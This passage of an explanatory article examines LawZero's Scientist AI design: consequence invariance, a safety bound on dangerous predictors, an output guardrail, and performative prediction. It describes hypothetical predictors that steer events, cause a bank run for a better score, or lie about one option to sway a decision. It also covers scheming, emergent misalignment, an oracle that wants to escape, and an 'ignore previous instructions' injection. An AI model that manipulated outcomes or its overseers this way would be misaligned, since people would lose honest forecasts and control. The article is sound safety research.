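The formal definition relies on swapping futures that are equally probable. Suppose a town will choose either a red flag or a blue one, and nothing in the past favours either colour. Now imagine exchanging red and blue in every possible future while leaving the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues write σ for a swap of this kind and σQ for the predictor after the swap has been applied to the questions, so that σQ(y | x) = Q(σy | σx). An objective is consequence-invariant if, for every allowed swap,

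J(Q) = J(σQ).

If training gave a predictor a better score because its answers led the town to choose red, the swap would change the score, and the objective would fail this test. The paper similarly requires that a training step from one predictor to another be exactly as probable as the step between their swapped versions.

The Bayesian posterior passes automatically. A swap leaves the past alone, so it leaves the dataset D alone, and it also preserves prior probabilities. Therefore

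P(σy | σx, D) = P(σy and σx and D) / P(σx and D) = P(y and x and D) / P(x and D) = P(y | x, D).

A partly trained network will usually not be invariant, because its errors can be lopsided by chance. The requirement therefore applies only to the objective and the training process, not to each predictor produced during training.

The flag example makes the idea look simpler than it is, because red and blue differ in many other ways and a genuine swap has to preserve the logic of the whole world. The swaps that the paper can guarantee mostly rearrange the results of future random events, such as coin tosses.

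### A random walk that forecasts can steer

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a whole number, z, that goes up or down by one at each step. The published forecast affects the chance of a step up. Any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance, so a forecast of 60% makes the chance 60%. A forecast below 25% makes the chance 25%, and one above 75% makes it 75%. Every forecast within the range is accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one over another.

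A predictor could use this freedom to steer z. Suppose it forecasts a 75% chance of a step up whenever z is below 10, and 25% whenever z is above 10. Starting from 0, z rises by half a unit per step on average, reaches 10 after about 20 steps, then stays nearby. Every forecast is accurate, but together they move z to a particular target.

The relevant swap exchanges up and down, which reflects the number line about 0. It also replaces each published forecast with its opposite, so that 75% becomes 25%. To make this a legitimate swap, the paper assumes that all possible published forecasts are equally probable under the prior. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

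Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

The steering predictor breaks this rule. It forecasts 75% when z is 5, so it would have to forecast 25% when z is −5. But it forecasts 75% there too, because −5 is also below 10.

The paper acknowledges that the rule does not stop a predictor from steering towards a target that the symmetry singles out. Reflection leaves 0 unchanged, for example, and a predictor that forecasts 25% when z is 5 and 75% when z is −5 satisfies the equation while pulling z back to 0 from both sides. A predictor that pushes positive values of z towards 10 and negative values towards −10 also satisfies it. Invariance prevents that predictor from favouring 10 over −10, but the predictor can still steer z towards whichever of the two is on the same side of 0 as z.

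More symmetry gives more protection. In a second version of the example, z moves around a circle, and a random shift after release makes every starting position equally likely. Any rotation of the circle is now an allowed swap, so the forecast has to be the same at every position and can't make z settle at a chosen one.

How far this carries over to the real world depends on how many symmetries exist among the outcomes people care about. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. Many of those outcomes probably have no close symmetric counterpart. For example, a future in which a system stays switched on differs in far more than a label from one in which somebody shuts it down, so the formal rule may offer little protection against steering towards the future in which it stays on. The plain-language ban on rewarding effects would still apply, because it doesn't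 depend on symmetry. The paper leaves the exact relationship between the two versions to future work.

Training that begins without any lopsidedness and treats mirrored predictors alike can still produce a lopsided predictor. It is just as likely to produce one that steers towards 10 as one that steers towards −10, but neither is necessarily unlikely. The paper therefore needs a separate safety theorem about how rarely training produces a dangerous predictor.

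### What the design still takes for granted

The largest missing piece is contextualisation, because Bengio and colleagues say what it must achieve but do not provide a completed algorithm. Their examples also leave the boundary between facts and claims unclear. They put "The Earth orbits the Sun" in factual syntax but treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. LawZero's plain-language account lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although scientists concluded this by combining many studies. Even a thermometer reading usually comes from a file that somebody typed or a machine that can break, so it could also be treated as a claim.

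Mistakes at this boundary matter because the predictor treats factual records as true. It can discount a false post by modelling why people write such things, but it doesn't scrutinise a falsehood labelled as a measurement in this way. Bengio and colleagues expect these errors to be rare and recommend checking data quality and making the predictor's answers more cautious. Today's language models will probably help with the labelling. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, suggested that they could label who said what and draw up a conservative list of verified facts, with some human oversight, and Bengio replied that this was the plan.

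The accuracy argument also depends on the assumption that facts about the world will usually explain the data better than facts about what people tend to say. This assumption is reasonable in many subjects. If a compound lowers blood pressure, that one fact helps to explain trial reports, patients' accounts and doctors' prescriptions in dozens of languages. Without it, the system would need a separate explanation for each. The assumption is weaker where people mostly copy one another, or where the facts left few traces. If several chronicles report a medieval king's private motives, the system may be able to explain them all equally well by supposing that later chroniclers copied the first, whether or not the first was right. The paper does not claim that the system would converge on the truth about moral questions.

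A harder problem is whether "X is true" will keep its meaning in subjects where training included no direct facts. The network might come to treat it as "a well-informed writer would say X". The two usually agree, but they differ when well-informed writers are wrong, which is when an independent judgement would be most useful.

This is a form of "eliciting latent knowledge", the name Paul Christiano and colleagues gave in 2021 to the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out instead of what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. They argue that the same words have to fit measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions across the whole dataset, so a distorted meaning would explain the data less well. That should catch many distortions, but it is less clear that it would catch this one, because the opinions of well-informed writers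 also stay the same in translation and mostly avoid contradiction. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named drift in the meaning of latent variables and said he could not completely rule it out.

The paper proposes testing the predictor by asking about the same claim in both kinds of syntax, checking whether paraphrases and translations change the answer, and looking at its answers on subjects where the training data contained mostly claims. The last test seems the most informative. For instance, researchers could take a field they know well, remove the direct facts about it from the training data, leave in people's claims, including popular mistakes, and see whether the predictor's factual answers repeat the mistakes.

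### What experiments exist

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind, or any other experiment that trained a model on contextualised data. In late November 2026, LawZero's list of research included one experimental paper, on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity.

In the spring 2026 interview, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment. In one, researchers would continue training a strong existing model with the new objective and contextualised data, and measure whether it becomes more honest without losing capability. In the other, they would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch. The first could be persuasive, but it would lack the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch.

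The nearest published evidence comes from models without this training. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability, as the bridge example requires. Each model received a short set of records, such as reports from sources with known track records or an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability of a claim, the probability of each possible explanation, and the probability of the claim under each explanation. Potash then compared the direct estimate for the claim with the average implied by the other estimates. Because he built the problems, he could also calculate the correct probability.

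He measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap between direct and averaged answers | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
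| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The two most consistent models had an average inconsistency of less than two percentage points, so ordinary training can already produce much of the consistency that LawZero wants. But consistency did not guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's error was about four times its inconsistency.

Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from beliefs that really conflict. In Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek, substantial conflicts remained after he allowed for the effect of wording. The average gap rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku on the hardest problems, which linked several claims and described the evidence in words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

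Within every model, larger inconsistencies tended to accompany larger errors. Part of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, but it still supports penalising inconsistency when the right answer is unknown. The results give less support to averaging over explanations as a way to improve an answer. Where Gemini's two answers differed widely, the averaged one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the averaged answers had larger errors than the direct ones, in DeepSeek's case mainly because of the probabilities it gave to the explanations.

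The comparison used only 95 problems, and Potash supplied the possible explanations himself. In LawZero's system, the Explainer would have to find the explanations, and no published experiment has tested whether it can.

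## What does the 2026 safety proof for such a predictor show?

Even if training gives a predictor no reason to steer events, it could by chance produce one whose answers do serious harm. The central theorem in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the probability of this. The limit is the product of two numbers, both unknown: the share of dangerous predictors among random, untrained networks with a given level of error, and the factor by which training might raise that share.

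### A guardrail on the predictor's own answers

The theorem concerns a predictor with a safety check around it. Before releasing an answer, ordinary code queries the predictor for the probability of a particular harm if the code releases the answer, and the probability if it doesn't. The system's designers choose the harm, which the paper calls H. For example, H might be that the system copies itself to an outside server.

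The guardrail compares the two estimates in log-odds. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least α, a threshold the designers set. The user sees "noprediction" instead of a number.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives this a 55% chance, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing that answer would lead to harm. LawZero doesn't estimate the risk of harm if the answer is withheld, but suppose it is 1%. The odds of harm are then 3 to 7 (about 0.43) with release and 1 to 99 (about 0.01) without it. Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, which adds 3.7 to the log-odds. If α were 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the answer.

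Measuring risk this way makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. Raising the risk from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 to the log-odds, the same as raising it from one in three to one in two.

The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. This is reasonable for questions about toxins, but a doctor who gets no answer about whether two drugs interact may hurt a patient. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis.

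The predictor also checks its own answers, so if it underestimates the harm they would do, the guardrail lets them through. The theorem is about how likely training is to produce a predictor that underestimates harm badly enough to matter.

### Which predictors count as dangerous?

Bengio and colleagues classify a predictor by its effect over the whole period in which people use it with its guardrail. They compare the probability of H over that period with what it would be if the system withheld every answer. They classify the predictor as dangerous if using it this way raises the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A_safe. The designers need this threshold as well as α because many small risks, each acceptable alone, can add up.

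The probabilities in this definition come from the Bayesian posterior, which can be wrong about the world. If a new compound is highly toxic but nothing in the training data indicates this, a predictor that helps people make it could count as safe, because the posterior assigns a low probability to harm. The theorem therefore concerns harmful departures from the posterior and gives no protection against hazards whose probability the posterior puts too low.

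Bengio and colleagues separately assume that a system giving exactly the posterior's answers, with the guardrail in place, would stay within A_safe. If it didn't, successful training would produce a dangerous predictor.

### The bound and its proof

The training objective J measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. A loss band is the set of predictors whose J falls within a narrow range, such as 0.30 to 0.31.

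To keep the comparison fair, the theorem compares trained networks with random networks in the same band, meaning those that happen to be equally close to the posterior. Almost every random network is useless, and a useless network is unlikely to carry out an elaborate harmful plan, so dangerous networks could be rare among useless networks without being rare among capable ones.

Imagine generating an enormous number of networks with random weights, sorting them into bands, and finding the share of dangerous ones in each band. R_shell is the largest of those shares. Now do the same for networks at any step of training, and divide the dangerous share in each band by the share among random networks in the same band. C_bad is a number that none of these ratios exceeds. The theorem is

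probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. At any step, a training run is in some band. Given that band, the chance that its predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad times the share of dangerous predictors among random networks in the band, and that share is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these chances, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

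If R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If C_bad is 10⁹ instead, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. These values are only illustrations.

The bound applies at every step of training, which is its advantage over a simpler result in the paper's appendix. The simpler result covers only the limit of perfect training, where the predictor matches the posterior and is therefore as safe as the posterior. Real training stops short of that limit, and the simpler result does not establish whether the predictors produced along the way are dangerous.

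### How much does the theorem assume?

The theorem requires only that some finite C_bad exists. If there are finitely many bands, one always exists, because the paper also assumes that training never produces a kind of predictor that had zero probability at the start. But C_bad could be so large that the bound is useless. Bengio and colleagues use informal arguments to support the important claim, that C_bad × R_shell is far below 1, and acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

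The bound can also be useless when training is safe. Suppose dangerous predictors make up 10⁻⁹ of one band and 10⁻³⁰ of another, and training raises the smaller share to 10⁻²⁰. That share is still negligible, but C_bad now has to be at least 10¹⁰, so the bound is at least 10. A more detailed version in the appendix avoids this problem by treating each band separately.

### Why might both numbers be small?

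The argument for a small R_shell applies to harms that take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to a large number of initially healthy users. To bring this about, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

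0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper presents this as a rough sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent.

The appendix gives a more careful version of the argument, which represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each question it could answer. In the simplest case, all the arrows in a loss band have the same length and every direction is equally likely. If only 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for the harm, on average 1% of an arrow's squared length lies in those dimensions. According to the paper's formula, the chance that at least 10% does is below 10⁻³¹³. A real predictor could answer vastly more questions, so its errors would be even less likely to concentrate in so few of them.

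Equal likelihood is a strong assumption, though. Some changes to a network's weights barely affect its loss, and networks that differ only in these ways can make up most of a band. Bengio and colleagues accept that if harmful errors tend to come with such changes, dangerous predictors could be much more common.

The paper argues that C_bad is small because consequence invariance forbids rewarding a predictor for what its answers cause, so training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Training could favour them only by accident, for instance if they happened to have some other feature that it favours. The paper also suggests that adding noise to training might reduce such accidents, but this needs further study.

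### Can counting random networks predict what training produces?

Researchers also debate why trained networks do well on new data, when so many settings of their weights fit the training data but fail elsewhere. According to the volume hypothesis, the settings that work on new data take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that fail, so almost any method of fitting the training data will find them. In its strongest version, the chance that training produces a particular network depends only on the network's initial probability and its loss. If that were true of Scientist AI, trained and random predictors in a narrow loss band would be nearly alike, and C_bad would be close to 1.

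Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider the strongest version probably false for real networks. Their measurements are broadly consistent with weaker versions, since networks deliberately trained to do badly on new data took up less of the space of possible weights than normal ones. They also estimated that random weights would have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like a trained language model with 31 million weights.

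They don't know how accurate this estimate is, and the chance of drawing any network with the same loss would be higher. Even so, the random networks that R_shell concerns are so rare at useful levels of accuracy that nobody could collect a sample by generating networks until enough accurate ones appeared.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from statistical physics to estimate how such networks are distributed. They studied small image classifiers whose weights could take only two values. They found the typical accuracy on new images among networks that classified every training image correctly, and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained in the usual way. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits.

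| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The gap shrinks as the data grows, which is encouraging for a system that would learn from an enormous dataset. But the trained networks were far more accurate on unseen images than typical random ones, even though nothing in training rewarded that accuracy. So training may still make a property more common without directly rewarding it.

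The accuracy gap may also understate the effect. In these experiments, the number of random networks fell rapidly away from the typical accuracy, and more steeply with more data. A trained network a few percentage points better than the typical random one could therefore belong to a very rare group, and C_bad measures this kind of increase in frequency. Training favoured a desirable property here, and the same tendency could make dangerous predictors rarer, but the experiments don't establish that.

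Other results are mixed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites experiments on small sets of digits in which randomly guessed networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, the volume hypothesis fails for networks that are wide compared with their depth.

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. Joe Carlsmith discussed the idea that schemers are likely because many different goals would lead to scheming, while a non-schemer's motives have to be benign. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that training isn't likely to produce one kind of network just because more networks of that kind are possible. If it were, trained networks would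 usually fail on new data, and they don't. One reply is that a count is still a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the training.

Bengio and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by counting, since they expect only a tiny minority of predictors to be dangerous, but the same objection applies if the argument relies on R_shell alone. Their theorem handles the objection better than most counting arguments do because C_bad allows for a difference between random and trained networks. Applying the theorem still requires evidence of how large that difference is, which research on image classifiers can't provide.

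### Could one fault cause thousands of errors?

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the chatbot example depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. If one in a million random predictors in some band instead had a single internal fault that made it approve all 10,000 harmful replies, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶, however many replies the harm requires.

Language models provide some evidence of shared faults. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on many unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity. These directions existed before the extra training and were common to four unrelated subjects. Blocking them during the extra training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them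 to the original model's activity, without extra training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to find models that reached the same loss on the narrow task but misbehaved less elsewhere. They found no strong examples.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it "remains contested" why a narrow task has such broad effects. These models learned to imitate ordinary human text and were then trained further on bad examples, and LawZero wants to avoid both. The findings therefore don't show that a Scientist AI would have such a fault, but they are a good reason not to treat thousands of harmful errors as independent.

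One gap in what a predictor has learned could cause all its mistakes, even if it has no plan or hidden personality. For example, a partly trained predictor might learn a lot of chemistry before it learns that its answers affect what people do. It would then give the same estimate of harm whether or not the system releases an answer. With no difference between the two estimates, the guardrail would release everything, including instructions for making toxins.

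Bengio and colleagues require training to include enough questions about the harm the predictor's answers might do, so this fault would increase the loss and should eventually disappear. But the theorem is supposed to cover predictors at every stage of training. They also suggest starting training with answers close to 50%, to avoid very low estimates of harm. That would help if the guardrail withheld answers whenever the estimated risk was above a fixed level, but it compares two estimates and registers no added risk if both are 50%.

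This would probably count as an honest mistake, which the paper places outside the scope of its argument. But the paper's formal definition of a dangerous predictor makes no exception for honest mistakes, so R_shell has to include them. A small R_shell is therefore most plausible for harms that no simple fault could cause.

### The proposed test

Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to prove the claim wrong. Researchers would train many networks from different random starting weights and record which loss bands they fall into. They would then search narrow bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training runs tend to end up. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would count against a small R_shell.

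A targeted search cannot measure how common dangerous predictors are, because it looks for them on purpose. Random sampling could, but to be 95% confident that their share of a band is below 10⁻⁹, researchers would need to draw about three billion random samples from that band without finding one. According to the paper, tests of this kind can refute the claim that R_shell is small but can't certify it on their own.

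The paper cites methods from statistical physics that estimate how many networks have each level of loss. Pakman and colleagues used a similar method, but on networks far smaller than a useful predictor would be. Their experiments used at most about 152,000 weights and 600 training images, and the longest took 645 hours.

For C_bad, the paper proposes comparing predictors in the same loss band and checking whether anything that influences training, such as gradient size, also predicts which of them are dangerous. A strong link would suggest that training could favour dangerous predictors by accident.

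Small artificial worlds may be the best place to start testing. Researchers who build the world themselves can calculate the correct posterior and identify exactly which predictors are dangerous. They could then train thousands of small predictors and count the dangerous ones directly, without estimating R_shell or C_bad separately. Such a test wouldn't settle what happens in large systems, but if dangerous predictors were common even in small worlds, that would cast doubt on the informal arguments.

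### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. It also calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee. The paper excludes several kinds of risk:

- People might deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. The toxin question is an example, so the guardrail is meant to help with a problem that the safety argument doesn't cover.
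- A predictor might make honest, uncoordinated mistakes because it lacked data or computing power.
- The data might be too poor to reveal a hazard, or somebody might have chosen the data or the prior to push the posterior towards harmful answers.
- Users might write queries designed to fool the system. The authors expect some resistance, because the predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something a person wrote and not as an order, but they leave a full analysis to future work.
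- Developers might build an agent on top of the predictor.
- Several predictors might interact in ways that make them unsafe together.

The designers also have to choose H. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and don't try to answer it. A predictor could pass every test for one harm and still pose a risk of another that nobody thought to specify.

No independent assessment of the theorem seems to have appeared since its release in July 2026. The closest is *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note about an earlier bound by Bengio and collaborators on the probability of harm. It asks whether anyone can enforce the condition behind such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee is meant to prove. The same question applies to C_bad. To know that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors, researchers need a way to recognise a dangerous predictor, or a good theory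 of what training favours. If they could reliably recognise one, they could check their trained predictor directly and would need the theorem much less.

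## Can a predictor cause what it predicts?

People act on forecasts, and their actions can change the event being forecast. Researchers call this performative prediction. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the name comes from "performative utterance", a term in the philosophy of language for words that do something, as a promise does. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public predictions of social events defeat themselves. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, recounts how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered this kind of claim in 1954. They proved that a correct public prediction exists as long as the outcome varies smoothly with the prediction.

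There may be several correct predictions, though, and they can lead to very different outcomes.

### A forecast that ruins a bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's forecast of the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.3. If it is 0.5 or higher, many withdraw their money and the probability of failure rises to 0.95.

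Two forecasts are self-consistent, meaning they are still correct after people read them. If the newspaper publishes 0.3, the chance of failure is 0.3, and if it publishes 0.95, the chance is 0.95. A forecast of 0.6 is not self-consistent, because publishing it would start a run and raise the chance to 0.95.

Now suppose the predictor's developers score it on what happens after publication, using the Brier penalty. When a forecast equals the true probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which gives

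0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

The predictor therefore scores better by publishing 0.95 and causing the failure. It would be honest in publishing either forecast, but the scoring rule rewards it for making the outcome more certain. Although the developers asked only for accuracy, their training would reward the predictor for causing the bank to fail.

The forecast with the best expected score can be dishonest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this can happen under any strictly proper scoring rule, even when only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the real probability once published. For example, suppose a bank's chance of failing is 20% plus half the published forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 40%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. Publishing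 0% gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.20, even though the bank then has a 20% chance of failing.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. They also proved that no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes. The yes-or-no rules don't help with the first bank, because they still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast.

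*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model, so that users can investigate a forecaster and penalise it if it fails. This can remove the incentive to manipulate events. However, the auditor would have to recognise manipulation, and if a forecaster gives a bank a 0.95 chance of failing and the bank then fails, the forecast looks good even if it caused the failure.

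Fornasiere and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a predictor risks systematic errors if it ignores its own influence on what it predicts, but may gain an incentive to use that influence if it accounts for it.

### Training only on the past

One remedy is to train the predictor on a fixed set of past records, an approach that LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance builds on. A new forecast can't change whether a bank failed last year, so training on those records can't reward the predictor for influencing outcomes.

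The drawback is that the predictor learns about events its answers did not affect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that such a system acts as if its answers made no difference, even when they do. If banks like the first one fail 30% of the time in the records, the predictor will publish 0.3 and be right. But if a weaker bank had a 60% chance of failing without any forecast, and its depositors reacted in the same way, the predictor would publish 0.6 and start a run. The run would harm depositors as much as if the predictor had aimed to cause it.

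The protection also depends on how developers use later data. In an example from the same paper, a stock-price predictor learns from prices recorded after traders have acted on its forecasts. This gives it an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast that a stock will be worthless within a week.

Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a safer way to retrain. The developers publish a forecast, record what happens, and fit the next forecast to that record as though the old forecast had not influenced it. For the first bank, repeating this process leads to 0.3 from any starting forecast below 0.5 and to 0.95 from any other. Training never rewards the predictor for making the bank fail, so the predictor isn't choosing between 0.3 and 0.95 in pursuit of a goal, but the arbitrary starting forecast still determines what happens to the bank.

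### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, can learn from new events without gaining from its influence over them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a version in which the oracle writes down an answer and a random device occasionally erases it before anyone sees it. When that happens, an automated system waits for the event and scores the hidden answer. Otherwise, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

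Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent and would like to escape, but manipulating its readers still earns it no reward. In the bank example, if depositors stay calm when there is no forecast, the oracle publishes 0.3. Publishing 0.95 would not increase its reward, because nobody sees the forecasts that are scored.

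Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast therefore made

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

after the oracle predicted 6. The self-consistent forecast was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for the ones that people saw.

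The design has practical limits too. A machine must be able to check the answer, so if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids real erasures by having them occur only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning.

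*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the imagined world should contain no other AI predictors, or that people there should ignore them all. As people come to rely on predictors, this world will look less like the real one. For example, if a city's hospitals used forecasts to plan their staffing, a prediction that assumes there are no forecasts might describe a staffing crisis that won't happen.

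A forecast that stops being true once people read it can still be useful. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A warning that a dam will burst succeeds if it leads engineers to repair the dam. The counterfactual oracle suits such questions, as long as its readers understand that it describes what would have happened without the warning.

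### Must a predictor ignore its own existence?

In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues also allowed questions that assume the answer will have no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. They acknowledged that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any number could seem valid. To manage this risk, they suggested asking a second copy of the system whether showing people the first copy's answer might cause harm.

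One objection is that a predictor that leaves out its own existence will give wrong answers, and not just about bank runs. In a world without the predictor, its computer chips and electricity would be used for other things, and the scientists who run it would have different jobs. The errors would probably be largest on the questions that matter most, because people are most likely to act on those answers. Heitzig similarly argues that once somebody has read the answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false, so the answer "describes the wrong world".

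Another worry is that blindness would not prevent influence. A predictor's answers affect events, and records of those events may end up in later training data. The predictor could then be passing information to its successors without representing that it was doing so.

In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues address the accuracy objection by no longer keeping the predictor blind to its own influence. They want it to forecast the effects of its released answers just as it would forecast the effects of a central banker's speech. They only partly address the worry about notes, because although the predictor keeps no memory between questions and training doesn't reward it for what its answers caused, those answers can still shape what later predictors learn.

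### Asking what each answer would do

LawZero's current approach is to ask how likely an event would be if the system released a particular answer, and to repeat the question for different answers. For the first bank, an accurate predictor would return 0.3 for every published forecast below 0.5 and 0.95 for all the others. Ordinary code can then search for a forecast that matches its own effect. In the notation of the 2026 paper, it looks for a number q that satisfies

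q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here Q is the predictor's estimate, Q̃ is the answer the system releases, y is the event and x is the context. The "do" marks an intervention, a change made from outside. A depositor who hears that a well-informed forecaster has put the chance of a bank's failure at 95% might reasonably infer that the forecaster has seen something alarming in the bank's accounts. But when code hypothetically sets the released answer to 95%, the predictor must not change its probabilities about the accounts. It may change only its probabilities about what happens next, such as how many depositors will withdraw their money.

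The predictor is trained towards a single set of probabilities, even when several forecasts would be self-consistent, because no learning signal passes back through the released answer. The choice between those forecasts is made only by the surrounding code, when it decides what to release.

The hypothetical answers are hard to get right. The newspaper publishes one forecast at a time, so nobody observes what would have happened if it had published a different number. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such counterfactuals accurately an open problem, and Heitzig lists the same problem as unsolved for a related method. The 2026 paper suggests creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This should help the predictor learn what an intervention is, but it is unclear how much it can learn about depositors from toy situations.

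An error in the predictor's estimates can also go unnoticed. Suppose the predictor wrongly estimates that the bank would fail with probability 0.95 even if the newspaper published 0.3. The search then finds only one self-consistent forecast, 0.95. The newspaper publishes it, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and banks in this position fail about as often as predicted. The records appear to confirm the forecast, and nobody learns that 0.3 would also have been correct if published. The forecast contributes to these failures even though training never rewarded the predictor for causing them. Withholding some forecasts at random, as the counterfactual oracle does, would help expose the error, but users would go without those forecasts.

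### Making predictors compete

A newspaper could instead ask how likely the bank is to fail if the paper publishes a reassuring forecast, and how likely if it publishes a warning. The honest answers are 0.3 and 0.95, so a newspaper that wants the bank to survive will publish the reassuring forecast.

But if the predictor's score depends on what happens next, it can influence this choice by giving a false answer about the option it wants the newspaper to avoid. If it claims that the bank would fail with probability 0.97 after a reassuring forecast, the warning looks slightly better, so the newspaper publishes it and the predictor's expected penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.0475. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor can rule out this kind of manipulation while letting the decision maker always take the best-looking option. Their result covers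 rules that treat all outcomes alike, which are attractive because nobody has to specify in advance how good each outcome is.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) avoids this result by using two or more predictors. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The decision maker judges each option by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives for it, then chooses the option with the best forecast.

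Hudson proves that it is then an equilibrium for every predictor to answer honestly, meaning that no predictor can gain by being the only one to change its answers. Other equilibria may exist, but in all of them the decision maker takes the option they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Each predictor also has an incentive to be honest about that option, and no incentive to lie about the others.

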